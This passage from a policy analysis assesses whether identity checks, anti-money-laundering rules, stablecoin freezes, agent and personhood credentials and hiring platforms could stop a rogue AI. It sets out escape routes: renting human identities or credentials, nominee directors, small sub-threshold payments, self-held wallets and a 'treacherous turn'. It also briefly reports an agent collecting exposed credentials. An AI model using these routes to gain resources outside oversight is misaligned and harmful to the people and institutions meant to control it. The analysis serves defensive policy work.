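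*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results with those of a second round ten years later. The first round consisted of 7,146 approaches to nearly 3,800 firms, and the second consisted of about 5,400 approaches.

| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Willing, with certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
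| Willing, with an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Willing, with no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The leakage rate depends on which approaches one counts. Between the first and second rounds, it went from about 9% to 10% of all emails, and from 22% to about 26% of replies. Among firms willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification at all rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The pool of firms changed between the rounds, so this may not be a real deterioration, but there is little sign of improvement, even though many new rules on company ownership were introduced in the decade between them.

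Firms in the countries that had written the rules followed them poorly. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 10 firms in the rich countries of the OECD to find one that asked for no identification, compared with more than 25 in offshore financial centres. In the United States most firms never answered, perhaps because they deal only with Americans. American firms sent 336 replies offering to provide a company, and 274 of those required no identification. Findley and colleagues think that the offshore centres had improved under pressure from the large countries that wrote the rules.

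Sharman reports that the firms' response and compliance varied little between obviously risky customers and others, though the firms were warier of consultants who looked like terrorist financiers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that compliance fell when a consultant offered to pay a premium, while mentioning international law had no significant effect.

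These figures come from email replies, and some of the firms might have asked for a passport before they handed anything over. Even so, they are the best measurement there is of a KYC rule in ordinary use. A 10% leakage is worse for defenders than it sounds, because a human fraudster may give up after a few refusals but software can keep sending requests. If every firm lets through one request in ten and no firm knows what the others have decided, an applicant who tries 30 firms has only about a 4% chance of being refused by all of them. A control that stops nine attempts in ten therefore stops very few persistent applicants unless the firms share information about them. American law allows banks to share suspicions about customers with one another but does not require it.

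### Who owns the company?

In 2021 Congress tried to deal with anonymous companies by passing the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell FinCEN which human beings owned or controlled them. The Treasury suspended this requirement for American companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what American owners had already reported. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in the United States must still report, but only their foreign owners.

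The law firm Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) points out that foreign owners may be able to avoid reporting by forming an American company instead of registering a foreign one. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* notes that the new rule leaves in place banks' separate duty to ask their company customers about ownership, as well as a New York law that covers foreign limited liability companies.

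The rollback could also be reversed, because the act is still law. A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, and the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, the government acknowledged in its brief that a future administration could restore the reporting requirement.

The original rule would not have stopped a rogue AI from opening a company. The act defined an owner as a natural person who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. If an AI ran a company through a hired director, the director could have listed himself as the owner, which would have been nearly true on paper. The form had no way to report that software controlled the company. FinCEN would still have had a human name to look up when something went wrong, which is useful to investigators.

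Recording a name helps only if somebody checks it. Britain's public register did not require proof of identity when Findley and colleagues examined it, and it included a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was given as Heaven. Britain has since begun to verify the identities of directors and owners.

### Do banks look harder at risky customers?

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, and banks face much heavier fines than the firms that sell companies, so they might be expected to be more careful. To test this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman registered 12 real companies and tried to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes the design. The companies came from places that banks should regard very differently, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea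 and Pakistan. The researchers wrote to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that help customers get accounts.

Under FATF's rules, banks should take a "risk-based approach", which means asking more of customers who look more dangerous. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. Companies with the terrorism profile were refused or ignored more often, but worried banks tended to refuse customers rather than ask them for more proof. Potential profit also made little difference, as a company with a turnover of $30 million got much the same treatment as one with $500,000.

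Findley and his co-authors suggest that banks behave this way because they follow scripts. A clerk opening a company account goes through a checklist, whoever is asking. If this is right, telling banks to watch out for rogue AIs would achieve little, and changing the checklist would be more useful.

Most banks never answered, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier version of the study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) counted 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails (22.7%). Most of the silence probably comes from banks that don't answer emails from abroad, rather than banks that spotted a suspicious request. The researchers had sent all the banks a harmless question beforehand, and about 75% did not answer it.

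About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner. ICIJ points out that any representative's passport would have been enough for those banks. A professional stand-in who rents out their identity may be the director of hundreds of companies without knowing what any of them does. This gap in the checks would help a rogue AI with one cooperative human more than forged documents would, and better forgery detection would not close it.

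### Paying without a bank

The AI could also avoid accounts by keeping its money in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls. Such a wallet is a pair of very large numbers, called keys. Anyone can send coins to an address derived from the public key, and whoever has the private key can spend them. A computer can generate the pair in an instant without applying to a firm, so no firm has a chance to check who is opening the wallet.

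Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that cryptocurrency takes away the control that governments have long had over money. A bank can stop a transfer or freeze an account. On a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions, thousands of computers process any payment with a valid signature, regardless of who signed it. Governments can still exert control at the ramps, which are the exchanges and other businesses where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Many of these must identify their customers by law, though Marino and Juels warn that some exchanges enforce the rules poorly or operate where there are none.

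An exchange's identity check on customers buying cryptocurrency only matters for money that starts out as dollars. An AI that steals cryptocurrency, or accepts it as payment for services, can build up funds without going through that check.

Bitcoin accounts can't be frozen, but issuers of the leading stablecoins can freeze their tokens, so Marino and Juels go too far when they write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. A stablecoin's issuer writes the program that tracks who holds the tokens, and the program includes a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the holder can no longer move the tokens there. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, says it had frozen more than $2 billion of its tokens by 2025. It had about $150 billion in circulation.

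In March 2025 Tether blocked wallets belonging to Garantex, a Russian exchange under American sanctions. Garantex said the wallets held the equivalent of about $28 million and suspended its services. The freeze did not put the people behind the exchange out of business for long. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on Grinex, which it described as a successor created by Garantex's staff. An issuer can also freeze an address only after somebody has connected it with a crime, so freezing is good at stopping a known thief from spending but poor at catching a payment from a wallet that nobody has noticed.

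The GENIUS Act of July 2025, the first US federal law on stablecoins, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to, and brings them under the Bank Secrecy Act. As passed, it takes effect by January 2027. Issuers will have to identify customers who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens with them. Most users do neither, because they get their tokens from an exchange or from each other, and may never deal with the issuer.

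FATF's rules have a similar limit. Since 2019 they have covered cryptocurrency businesses, which must identify their customers and pass on the names of the sender and the recipient when one business transfers coins to another. FATF warned in 2025 that most illicit activity on blockchains now involved stablecoins. But these duties fall on businesses, so they don't apply when a payment goes directly from one self-held wallet to another.

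### Software that pays for itself

Developers have meanwhile been making it easier for legitimate AI agents to spend money, and their systems would also be useful to a rogue AI. One such system is x402, started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and named after the code web servers use for "payment required". Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *SoK*. An agent requests something from a server, such as a dataset or computing time. The server replies with code 402 and machine-readable instructions on how much to pay and where. The agent pays, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request, and the server delivers.

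The system is designed so that the seller and the agent need no existing relationship, since it would be absurd to open an account to buy a tenth of a cent's worth of data. Skipping the account also removes the step where a seller would normally ask who the customer is.

Mao and colleagues report that in early 2026 x402 had early users but no formal standard, and that its most mature rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, was already in live use. That protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, also lets an agent put down a deposit and draw on it over time. Other proposals include spending limits and a way to cancel an agent's authority. These measures help owners restrain their own agents, but they do nothing about an agent without an owner unless sellers refuse to deal with agents that cannot show whose they are. Know-your-agent checks are based on this idea.

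Companies that process stablecoin payments can screen addresses against lists of known criminals, and the issuer can freeze the coins. For now, x402 and similar protocols are mostly used to pay for things that computers sell to other computers. They would help a rogue AI buy data or computing time without a person's name on the bill, but a person hired to help the AI would probably still want to be paid in dollars.

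So he goes to an exchange, which runs the first proper identity check on the payment. The check identifies the helper but reveals almost nothing about who hired him. He passes because he is a real customer with a real driving licence, and he may truthfully tell the exchange that he earned the money by installing computer equipment. The exchange can see the address that paid him, but unless that address is already on a list, it looks like any other client's.

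### How much criminal money gets caught

Nobody has yet measured how well these controls work against an AI, so the closest evidence is their record against criminals, which looks very poor at first sight. UN News (2011) reported that the United Nations' drugs and crime office estimated that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1% of illicit flows.

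The policy researcher Ronald Pol gives a harsher assessment in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), putting the whole system's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities recover about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol told ACC Docket, in *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*, that he found rates between 0.1% and 3.3% when he compared individual countries.

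European figures are a little higher. A working paper for EU justice ministers in January 2026 put organised crime's annual income at €139 billion or more and the share that governments confiscate at below 2%, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. An EU report that the same news service covered in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* put the share seized at 2.2% or 4.4%, depending on whether criminal revenue is estimated at €188 billion or €92 billion. Seizing money is also easier than confiscating it, which requires a court to take it permanently.

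Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday regard the denominator of these fractions as guesswork, because there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in single countries (*Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, 2018). Without concluding that the controls work, they criticize governments for building an enormous system and making very little effort to find out whether they do. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), Judge and Kashyap call the American system complicated, expensive and apparently far from effective, though they admit that effectiveness is hard to measure.

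A more basic objection to judging the controls by seizures is that seizure statistics leave out refusals, such as when a bank won't open an account for a drug dealer. The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the controls work largely by making crime more expensive. Its example comes from a study of six Dutch police investigations into brokers who moved drug money from the Netherlands to Colombia. A typical shipment was €300,000. The brokers paid about 3% to change small notes into €500 notes, another 2–3% to a courier with a specially altered suitcase, and more to cover flights, management and occasional arrests. In total, moving the money cost 10–15% of its value, compared with perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer.

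There are only six cases, all involving people who chose to smuggle cash and were caught. Other traffickers may have used banks without difficulty. A reader of the blog also pointed out that the study described its explanation for the use of such an expensive method as speculative. Still, the basic point seems right, because traffickers would have little reason to pay a stranger to fly cash to Bogotá if they could easily use a bank.

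Another commenter objected that the fees go to other criminals, so the underworld as a whole loses nothing. Against a rogue AI, having to pay these criminals would make the controls more effective, because the brokers and couriers are people who may cheat it, get arrested or talk. A 15% cost could also hurt the AI more than it hurts a cocaine dealer with huge margins. An AI that spends $100 on computing for every $110 it earns can grow slowly, but if it loses 15% of its income to fees, it has $93.50 left and cannot pay for the computing. The same loss would have little effect on an AI that lives by theft.

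### Large sums and small wages

Payment controls work best against someone who has to move a lot of ordinary money. The business email fraud in METR's scenario would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and victims would pay nearly all of it into bank accounts. If a mule's account can take $10,000 before the bank closes it, moving $100 million would use up 10,000 accounts, almost the number of mules that Europol's operation found in 2023. Larger accounts would reduce the number needed, but they usually belong to companies, and monitoring software flags events like a new company receiving $500,000 from a stranger in its first week.

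Wages, however, can be small enough to fall below the thresholds for closer scrutiny. American rules require a bank to report a suspicious transaction if it involves at least $5,000, and to pass on details of the sender with a transfer of $3,000 or more. FATF lets countries apply lighter rules to cryptocurrency transfers below $1,000. An AI could pay 200 people $50 each for errands, spending $10,000 in total, and each payment would be below all of these limits.

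In 2006, Levi and Reuter noticed the same weakness in controls on terrorist finance. Modern terrorists need little money, so the controls are unlikely to cut off their funds, though they may produce useful intelligence. A rogue AI's needs would vary more. It might need tens of thousands of dollars for a rack of graphics processors but only a few hundred to pay someone to plug them in.

Governments could lower the limits, but false alarms could then far outnumber real cases. If one in every million $50 payments came from a rogue AI, and banks' software caught all of those while wrongly flagging only one innocent payment in a thousand, about a thousand people would have to explain an ordinary payment, such as a babysitter's fee, for each real case. Banks could not investigate all these alarms properly and, judging by the experiments on company accounts, would probably treat the checks as a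 formality.

Small payments on a public ledger are easier to trace than to stop. If the man in Ohio becomes uneasy and goes to the police, he can show them the address that paid him. Investigators can then see where else that address sent money, ask the exchanges which customers received it, and ask the issuer to freeze any remaining stablecoins. Marino and Juels note that users can create as many addresses as they like and use services that obscure the links between them, so investigators may not be able to trace the payments far. But a regulated exchange will have the real name of every helper who cashed out there.

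## Identifying AI agents and proving who is human

When the Ohio helper converts his pay into dollars, the exchange learns his name but not who hired him. That information would be available if every AI agent had to identify the person or company it acts for before posting a job or sending money. An ordinary agent could do this, but a rogue AI acts for no one and will not admit it. An identification scheme therefore affects a rogue AI only where people and companies refuse to deal with anyone who has not identified themselves.

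### Labels, blocklists and default-deny

A freelance website, where a rogue AI could earn money and hire people, might ask applicants to say whether they are AI systems. Some laws also rely on disclosure. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may still not know which AI it is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes American bills that would have made people disclose that they were using a bot, but not who they were. Disclosure rules also work only if they are obeyed, and a rogue AI can falsely claim to be human.

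The site could instead keep a blocklist of accounts, internet addresses and agents that have caused trouble, and admit everyone else. This stops an agent that keeps coming back under the same name. But an AI can easily take a new name, and a new copy of it won't be on any blocklist.

Under a default-deny rule, the site would refuse every applicant who has not proved who they are. A rogue AI without proof would not get in, even under a new name. But the rule has to cover people as well as agents, because if the site demands a credential only from software, the AI will apply as a person. The site therefore needs one kind of proof for agents and another for humans, and honest applicants have to take the trouble to get the kind that applies to them.

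"IDs for AI Systems", by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, is less strict than default-deny. It recommends limited experiments and says services should still admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how much those systems can do. If governments or companies required IDs, the most suitable places would be services that move large sums or put AI systems in contact with people, such as crowdwork platforms. Freelance sites are therefore among the places where default-deny is easiest to defend.

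The rule would be hard to apply much more widely. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that many services also deal with ordinary programs, which have no IDs. A weather service that refused all software without an ID would cut off thousands of harmless phone apps.

### How an agent credential works

An agent credential is a digitally signed statement of whom an AI agent acts for and what it is permitted to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most complete designs. It extends two existing standards: OAuth 2.0, which lets someone give an app access to their calendar, and OpenID Connect, which lets them log in to one website with an account from another.

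Suppose a translator wants her agent to hire a proofreader on a freelance site. She logs in to her email provider, a government digital wallet or another service that already knows who she is, and authorises the agent. The resulting credential identifies her and the agent, and states that the agent may hire proofreaders on that site, spending up to $200, until Friday.

The issuer then signs the credential with a private key, like the one that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changes $200 to $2,000, the signature no longer matches the text, and the site rejects the credential.

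When the agent applies for an account, the site checks the credential's signature, expiry date and permissions. It must also check that the credential belongs to this agent, since a thief could attach a genuine credential to a different agent. One solution is for the agent to sign each request with its own private key. The site can then enforce the spending limit itself. South and colleagues prefer this to writing a budget into the agent's instructions, because the agent may misread them or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them.

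If something goes wrong, the translator or the issuer revokes the credential. Sites must either check a list of revoked credentials or accept only credentials that expire within hours. Chan, Wei and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke a credential. That question matters if an AI goes rogue while holding a valid credential, because the credential keeps working until somebody notices.

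A signature proves only that an issuer vouched for the agent, so its value depends on how carefully the issuer checks. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because bad sites had more to gain from a badge. If the freelance site accepts credentials from 50 issuers, a rogue AI needs only one of them to be careless.

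Agents that people run on their own machines are even harder to identify, because no AI company issues their IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the details to future work but suggests copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address but doesn't check who the applicant is. An equally automatic service for agents would probably give a rogue AI an ID as readily as it would any other applicant.

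### Signed web traffic and the American standards

Websites have usually recognised bots by a name the bot sends with each request, such as OpenAI's "GPTBot", but any program can send the same name. Under a newer method, the bot's operator publishes a public key and the bot signs its requests, so the website can check where they came from. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies this idea to agents that shop and pay.

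Signing helps honest bots avoid being mistaken for impostors, but it does little to stop a bot that sends no signature. An unsigned request may come from a person using an ordinary browser, so a site that refused all unsigned requests would lose its human visitors.

Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance to a website, with a simpler layout and higher limits to attract them. The site could then require IDs there. In early 2025 they warned that this might need to happen soon, because agents still struggled with pages designed for people but might improve. Agents have since become much better at using such pages, so they now have less reason to use a separate entrance.

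In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how organisations should identify their AI agents. NIST's February 2026 concept paper on the subject drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October NIST published ten principles, which Booth (2026) introduced in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and the agent should leave a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

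These principles are mostly for organisations that know they have agents and want to control them. A related post from August, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), warned against letting agents use their owners' passwords, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. The Japanese technology site @IT, which summarised the post, reports that distinguishing people from agents in consumer services remains an open problem. A freelance site would have to solve that problem to keep out a rogue AI that applied for work posing as a person.

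NIST's work may do more good by making credentials harder to steal. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent collected exposed Hugging Face credentials. Most of them would probably have been useless to it if they had expired within an hour or worked only with a key on the owner's machine.

### Know-your-agent checks in late 2026

Banks and payment companies call their version of these checks "know your agent" (KYA), after the know-your-customer rules. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs the business technology arm of the Chinese payments group Ant, told a conference in September that a bank needs to know who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

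That month Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced that they would develop common standards for this, The Straits Times reported in *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Know Your Agent* (2026), they want every agent to be linked to a verified operator, cardholder or company and to meet common requirements for security and behaviour. The networks would keep monitoring an agent's transactions after admitting it.

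So far the companies are exploring common principles, and each network will keep its own checks and make its own decisions, so an agent that one network has refused may be able to try another. The companies have not announced a common rule for agents without a credential, the case that matters most for a rogue AI. They also have not specified what evidence an operator must provide or how quickly one network would act on another's revocation.

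Ant's own system is further along. Ten digital wallets, including Alipay and GCash, are building it into their security, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. The system gives each agent a digital identity and an "Agent Trust Rating" that certifies what the agent may do.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots from November. In one, agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. The software company Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and the company BILL then completes the payment. In the other, an agent belonging to the South Korean company Hyundai Card managed euros in a Frankfurt account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card had digitally signed a mandate setting out what the agent could do. When the agent asked to exchange currency, Kinexys's own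 agent checked the request against the mandate and could then make the trade, refuse it or pass it to a person.

In both pilots, well-known companies supplied the agents to partners that were expecting them. The pilots are a reasonable test of whether the credentials work for honest agents, but they don't show how often an agent without a credential could get past the checks by pretending to be a person.

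Banks already face that problem when people open accounts. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says that nearly half of the agent activity it detected took place during account opening (Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*). That figure leaves out any agents BioCatch missed, and the company has an interest in making the problem look large. A bank can block all agents, admit approved ones or admit any, but it first has to tell whether it is dealing with a person or an agent. The signs are also ambiguous, because a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks like fraud but is routine for an agent running an errand, as a payments executive told Daly.

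Any default-deny rule for payments has a large gap, because nobody has to apply for a cryptocurrency wallet. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain lend and exchange coins, has no account check either.

### Could an AI have a registered legal identity?

A credential ties an agent to a person, but it may be hard to say what "the agent" is. An AI can copy itself 17 times for one task and delete the copies an hour later. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) therefore proposes that the law identify AIs in two ways. "Thin" identification connects each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification distinguishes individual AIs, as lasting entities with stable goals, so that the law can punish the one that did the harm.

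One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other AIs. Only contracts with the certificate would bind the company, and they could always be traced to the owner.

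Arbel and colleagues expect the rest to follow from self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would share control only with AIs that want the same things. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and die out. Those that survived would behave like coherent actors and would avoid breaking the law because damages would take resources they needed. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough and discuss making parts of the scheme compulsory.

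The A-corp could help a rogue AI as well as hinder it. It would let the AI lawfully own a rack of servers or rent a building without a cooperative human director. The A-corp would still need a human owner, but the AI could hire one, just as launderers hire stand-ins to front their companies. However, a court can seize a registered company's assets more easily than coins in a private wallet, and the risk of losing property could give the AI a reason to obey the law.

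The threat of losing property deters an AI only while it expects that the courts can enforce it. Arbel and colleagues discuss "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. An A-corp that had built up money and machines for years would be well placed to make such a turn.

### Proving that someone is human

None of this stops a rogue AI from applying as a person. The freelance site could demand a passport scan and a selfie from everyone, but then it would hold thousands of passport scans, and AI tools can fake both. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is human, designed to reveal nothing else about them.

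Someone first enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a company. The issuer checks that they are a real person and have not enrolled before. This check should include something the person had to do offline, such as attend an appointment or obtain a passport, because an AI cannot turn up in person. The issuer then puts one signed credential on the person's phone.

When the person joins the freelance site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything more. This one shows that the person holds a valid credential that nobody has used on the site before. To make reuse detectable, the phone commonly stores a secret number *s* and combines it with the site's name *d* to make a pseudonym, *p* = H(*s*, *d*). H is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs so that nobody can practically recover them. The same person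 always gets the same pseudonym on the same site, so the site can detect a second attempt to join. The person's pseudonym on another site is different, and nobody can match the two, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

Adler and colleagues based the design on two things that AI systems could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and defeat advanced cryptography. The second limit looks less safe to rely on now. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. They are withholding the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any personhood credential relies on the weak methods. Issuers that still use older cryptography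 would be wise to replace it before many services depend on their credentials.

### What issuers have deployed

The largest system of this kind is World (formerly Worldcoin), co-founded by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives each person a World ID. It had about 6 million users in July 2024. By 2026 it had 18 million, who had used their IDs 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. Those users are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a site that admitted only people with a World ID would turn away almost everyone.

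World has struggled to grow. Regulators in Spain, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere have banned it or taken action against it. The company behind it has laid off staff, plans to shrink in most countries and now hopes to earn money by charging businesses for its proof-of-human checks (Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*). In March 2026 it introduced AgentKit, which lets an agent show that a verified human stands behind it. In October it added tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

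The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues a similar credential. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) found that the private market is fragmented. A credential from one company may not work everywhere, so people may need several, and each additional company that holds their data could lose it or go out of business.

### Lending a credential

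A rogue AI can get past these checks without breaking them by renting an identity, as it can with a bank account. It can pay one person to enrol honestly, open an account on a freelance site and hand over the password. The AI then controls an account that the site has verified as human.

Adler and colleagues expected that if services let people use a credential without limits, "authentication farms" would appear, where workers verify accounts and pass them to AI systems. Similar businesses already solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. Agent credentials have the same weakness, since a helper can authorise the AI as his own agent and become its nominal principal.

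People have long bought and sold accounts, but the size of the market is uncertain. One estimate that Adler and colleagues cite put the underground market for registering accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

Borrowing someone's proof that they are human may be cheap. World has given people cryptocurrency for enrolling, and Matt Moynahan, a critic who runs a security company, describes its typical user as a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signed up for $40 in tokens. That description is a jibe rather than a measurement, but someone willing to have their eyes scanned for $40 might lend out the resulting credential for a similar amount.

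Issuers can make credentials less convenient to lend. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or to require regular proof that the original holder still has them. World says that services can now check whether the same verified human is present throughout a session. If the freelance site asked for a live face check before every withdrawal, the helper would have to be available each time. The AI could still borrow the credential, but it would be paying something closer to a wage than a one-off fee.

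### Does identification still help?

Supporters of personhood credentials can reply that the aim is to limit how many accounts one person can supply. Suppose the freelance site accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential. An AI that wants one account needs only one helper, but an AI that wants 1,000, perhaps to run a fraud that loses accounts every day, needs at least 334, even if each helper has enrolled with all three issuers.

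Needing so many people also makes the AI easier to expose. If each helper independently had a 2% chance of reporting the arrangement in a given month, an AI with one helper would have a 98% chance of going unreported that month, while an AI with 334 helpers would have about a 0.1% chance. The 2% is only an illustration, and a single report would expose only a few accounts. But the limit hurts an AI that needs many accounts much more than one that needs only a small, hidden presence.

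The limit also applies to each website separately. A helper who has opened an account on the freelance site can use the same credential on 50 other sites, and nobody can link his pseudonyms to one another. If the freelance site bans him, he can still use the others. One helper could therefore give an AI a small presence on sites across much of the internet.

Identification might also help trace whoever is responsible for an agent, but personhood credentials are designed to keep their holders anonymous. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, they therefore don't help an agent's victim find out which principal to sue. Agent credentials can make the principal traceable. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare them to car licence plates, which identify the driver only to people with access to the register. A trusted intermediary could hold the principal's name and release it for a criminal investigation,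 much as internet providers do with their customers' details.

The trail from a borrowed credential ends at the lender, who may be able to give investigators little more than a payment address. The risk of being caught might discourage some people from lending, at least where the police would pursue them. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that makes scam calls through many sub-agents. The IDs lead police back to the original agent and its user, but the paper acknowledges that they might only save time in this case, because police could also trace internet addresses.

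Investigators may be able to trace some agents without registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting a "canary", a distinctive phrase or idea, into material the agent will read. The model's provider then searches its logs for the canary to find the customer's account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid them, and canaries based on meaning survived attempts to paraphrase or filter them. This method could identify an AI that used a company's servers through somebody's account. It would not work on an AI that ran a copied model on its own machines, because no company would have the logs.

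### The privacy objection

Many people would object to proving anything about themselves to use a website. Anonymity protects dissidents and whistleblowers, and a government that issues personhood credentials could refuse them to its critics. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often struggle to keep theirs. Even if the cryptography hides everyone's name, people may not trust it and may censor themselves.

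Adler and colleagues reply that the likely alternative is worse. Companies and governments will probably demand legal names if bots overwhelm websites, as China has proposed with a national system that connects online activity to people's identities. A personhood credential reveals less than a passport scan, and the issuer cannot see where its holder uses it. A choice of issuers also makes it harder for any one of them to shut people out. Adler and colleagues admit that websites could still track people in other ways, such as through their browsers.

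This is a good answer to the fear that the credential itself will be used for surveillance. It does less to prevent exclusion, because several issuers can all fail to reach the same refugee. Adler and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by requiring credentials only for extra features, not for the basic service. But this does not keep out a rogue AI, which can use the basic service without a credential.

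A freelance site could let anyone browse jobs or write messages without proving they are human, and ask for a credential only from those who want to hire a stranger or withdraw money. A dissident could still speak there anonymously. A refugee without papers could read the job advertisements but could not collect his wages.

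## Controlling who can hire people online

Some hiring sites already accept software as a client. The best known is RentAHuman, which the engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire on its homepage. A rogue AI could use such a site to find someone to install its graphics processors. It could also use an ordinary freelance site by posing as a human client.

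### How an agent hires someone

Suppose an agent needs a photograph of a shop in Leeds. Its developer first connects it to RentAHuman using either an API key, a kind of password that lets one program send requests to another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), the agent then searches for workers by location and hourly rate, and messages a suitable person if it finds one. Otherwise it posts a "bounty", a public listing with instructions and a price, and chooses from the people who apply.

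The agent then puts the money in escrow, where the platform holds it until the job is finished. It can pay by card or in USDC, a stablecoin, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the site's programming interface. The worker takes the photograph and uploads it, sometimes with location data attached. The agent compares the photograph with the instructions and releases the payment. Once the developer has connected the agent, no human on the client's side has to do anything.

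The site's homepage advises clients to check a worker's verification before choosing, but it mentions no similar check on clients. Even the workers' verification may not mean much, since Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI* reported that the site, in its first weeks, was selling workers a verified badge for $9.99 a month.

Agents have hired people this way, though usually with a human closely involved. The journalist Reece Rogers applied for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, and an agent accepted him almost immediately. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka insanları nasıl "kiralamaya" başladı?* reports that the agent messaged him every 30 minutes to ask whether he had delivered the flowers, and also sent requests to his work email. The job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up.

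Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In 2026 its agent Luna set up a shop in San Francisco, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs was the legal employer, so Luna had a principal with a name and an address. A rogue AI would have to find a substitute for such a principal.

### What clients have asked for

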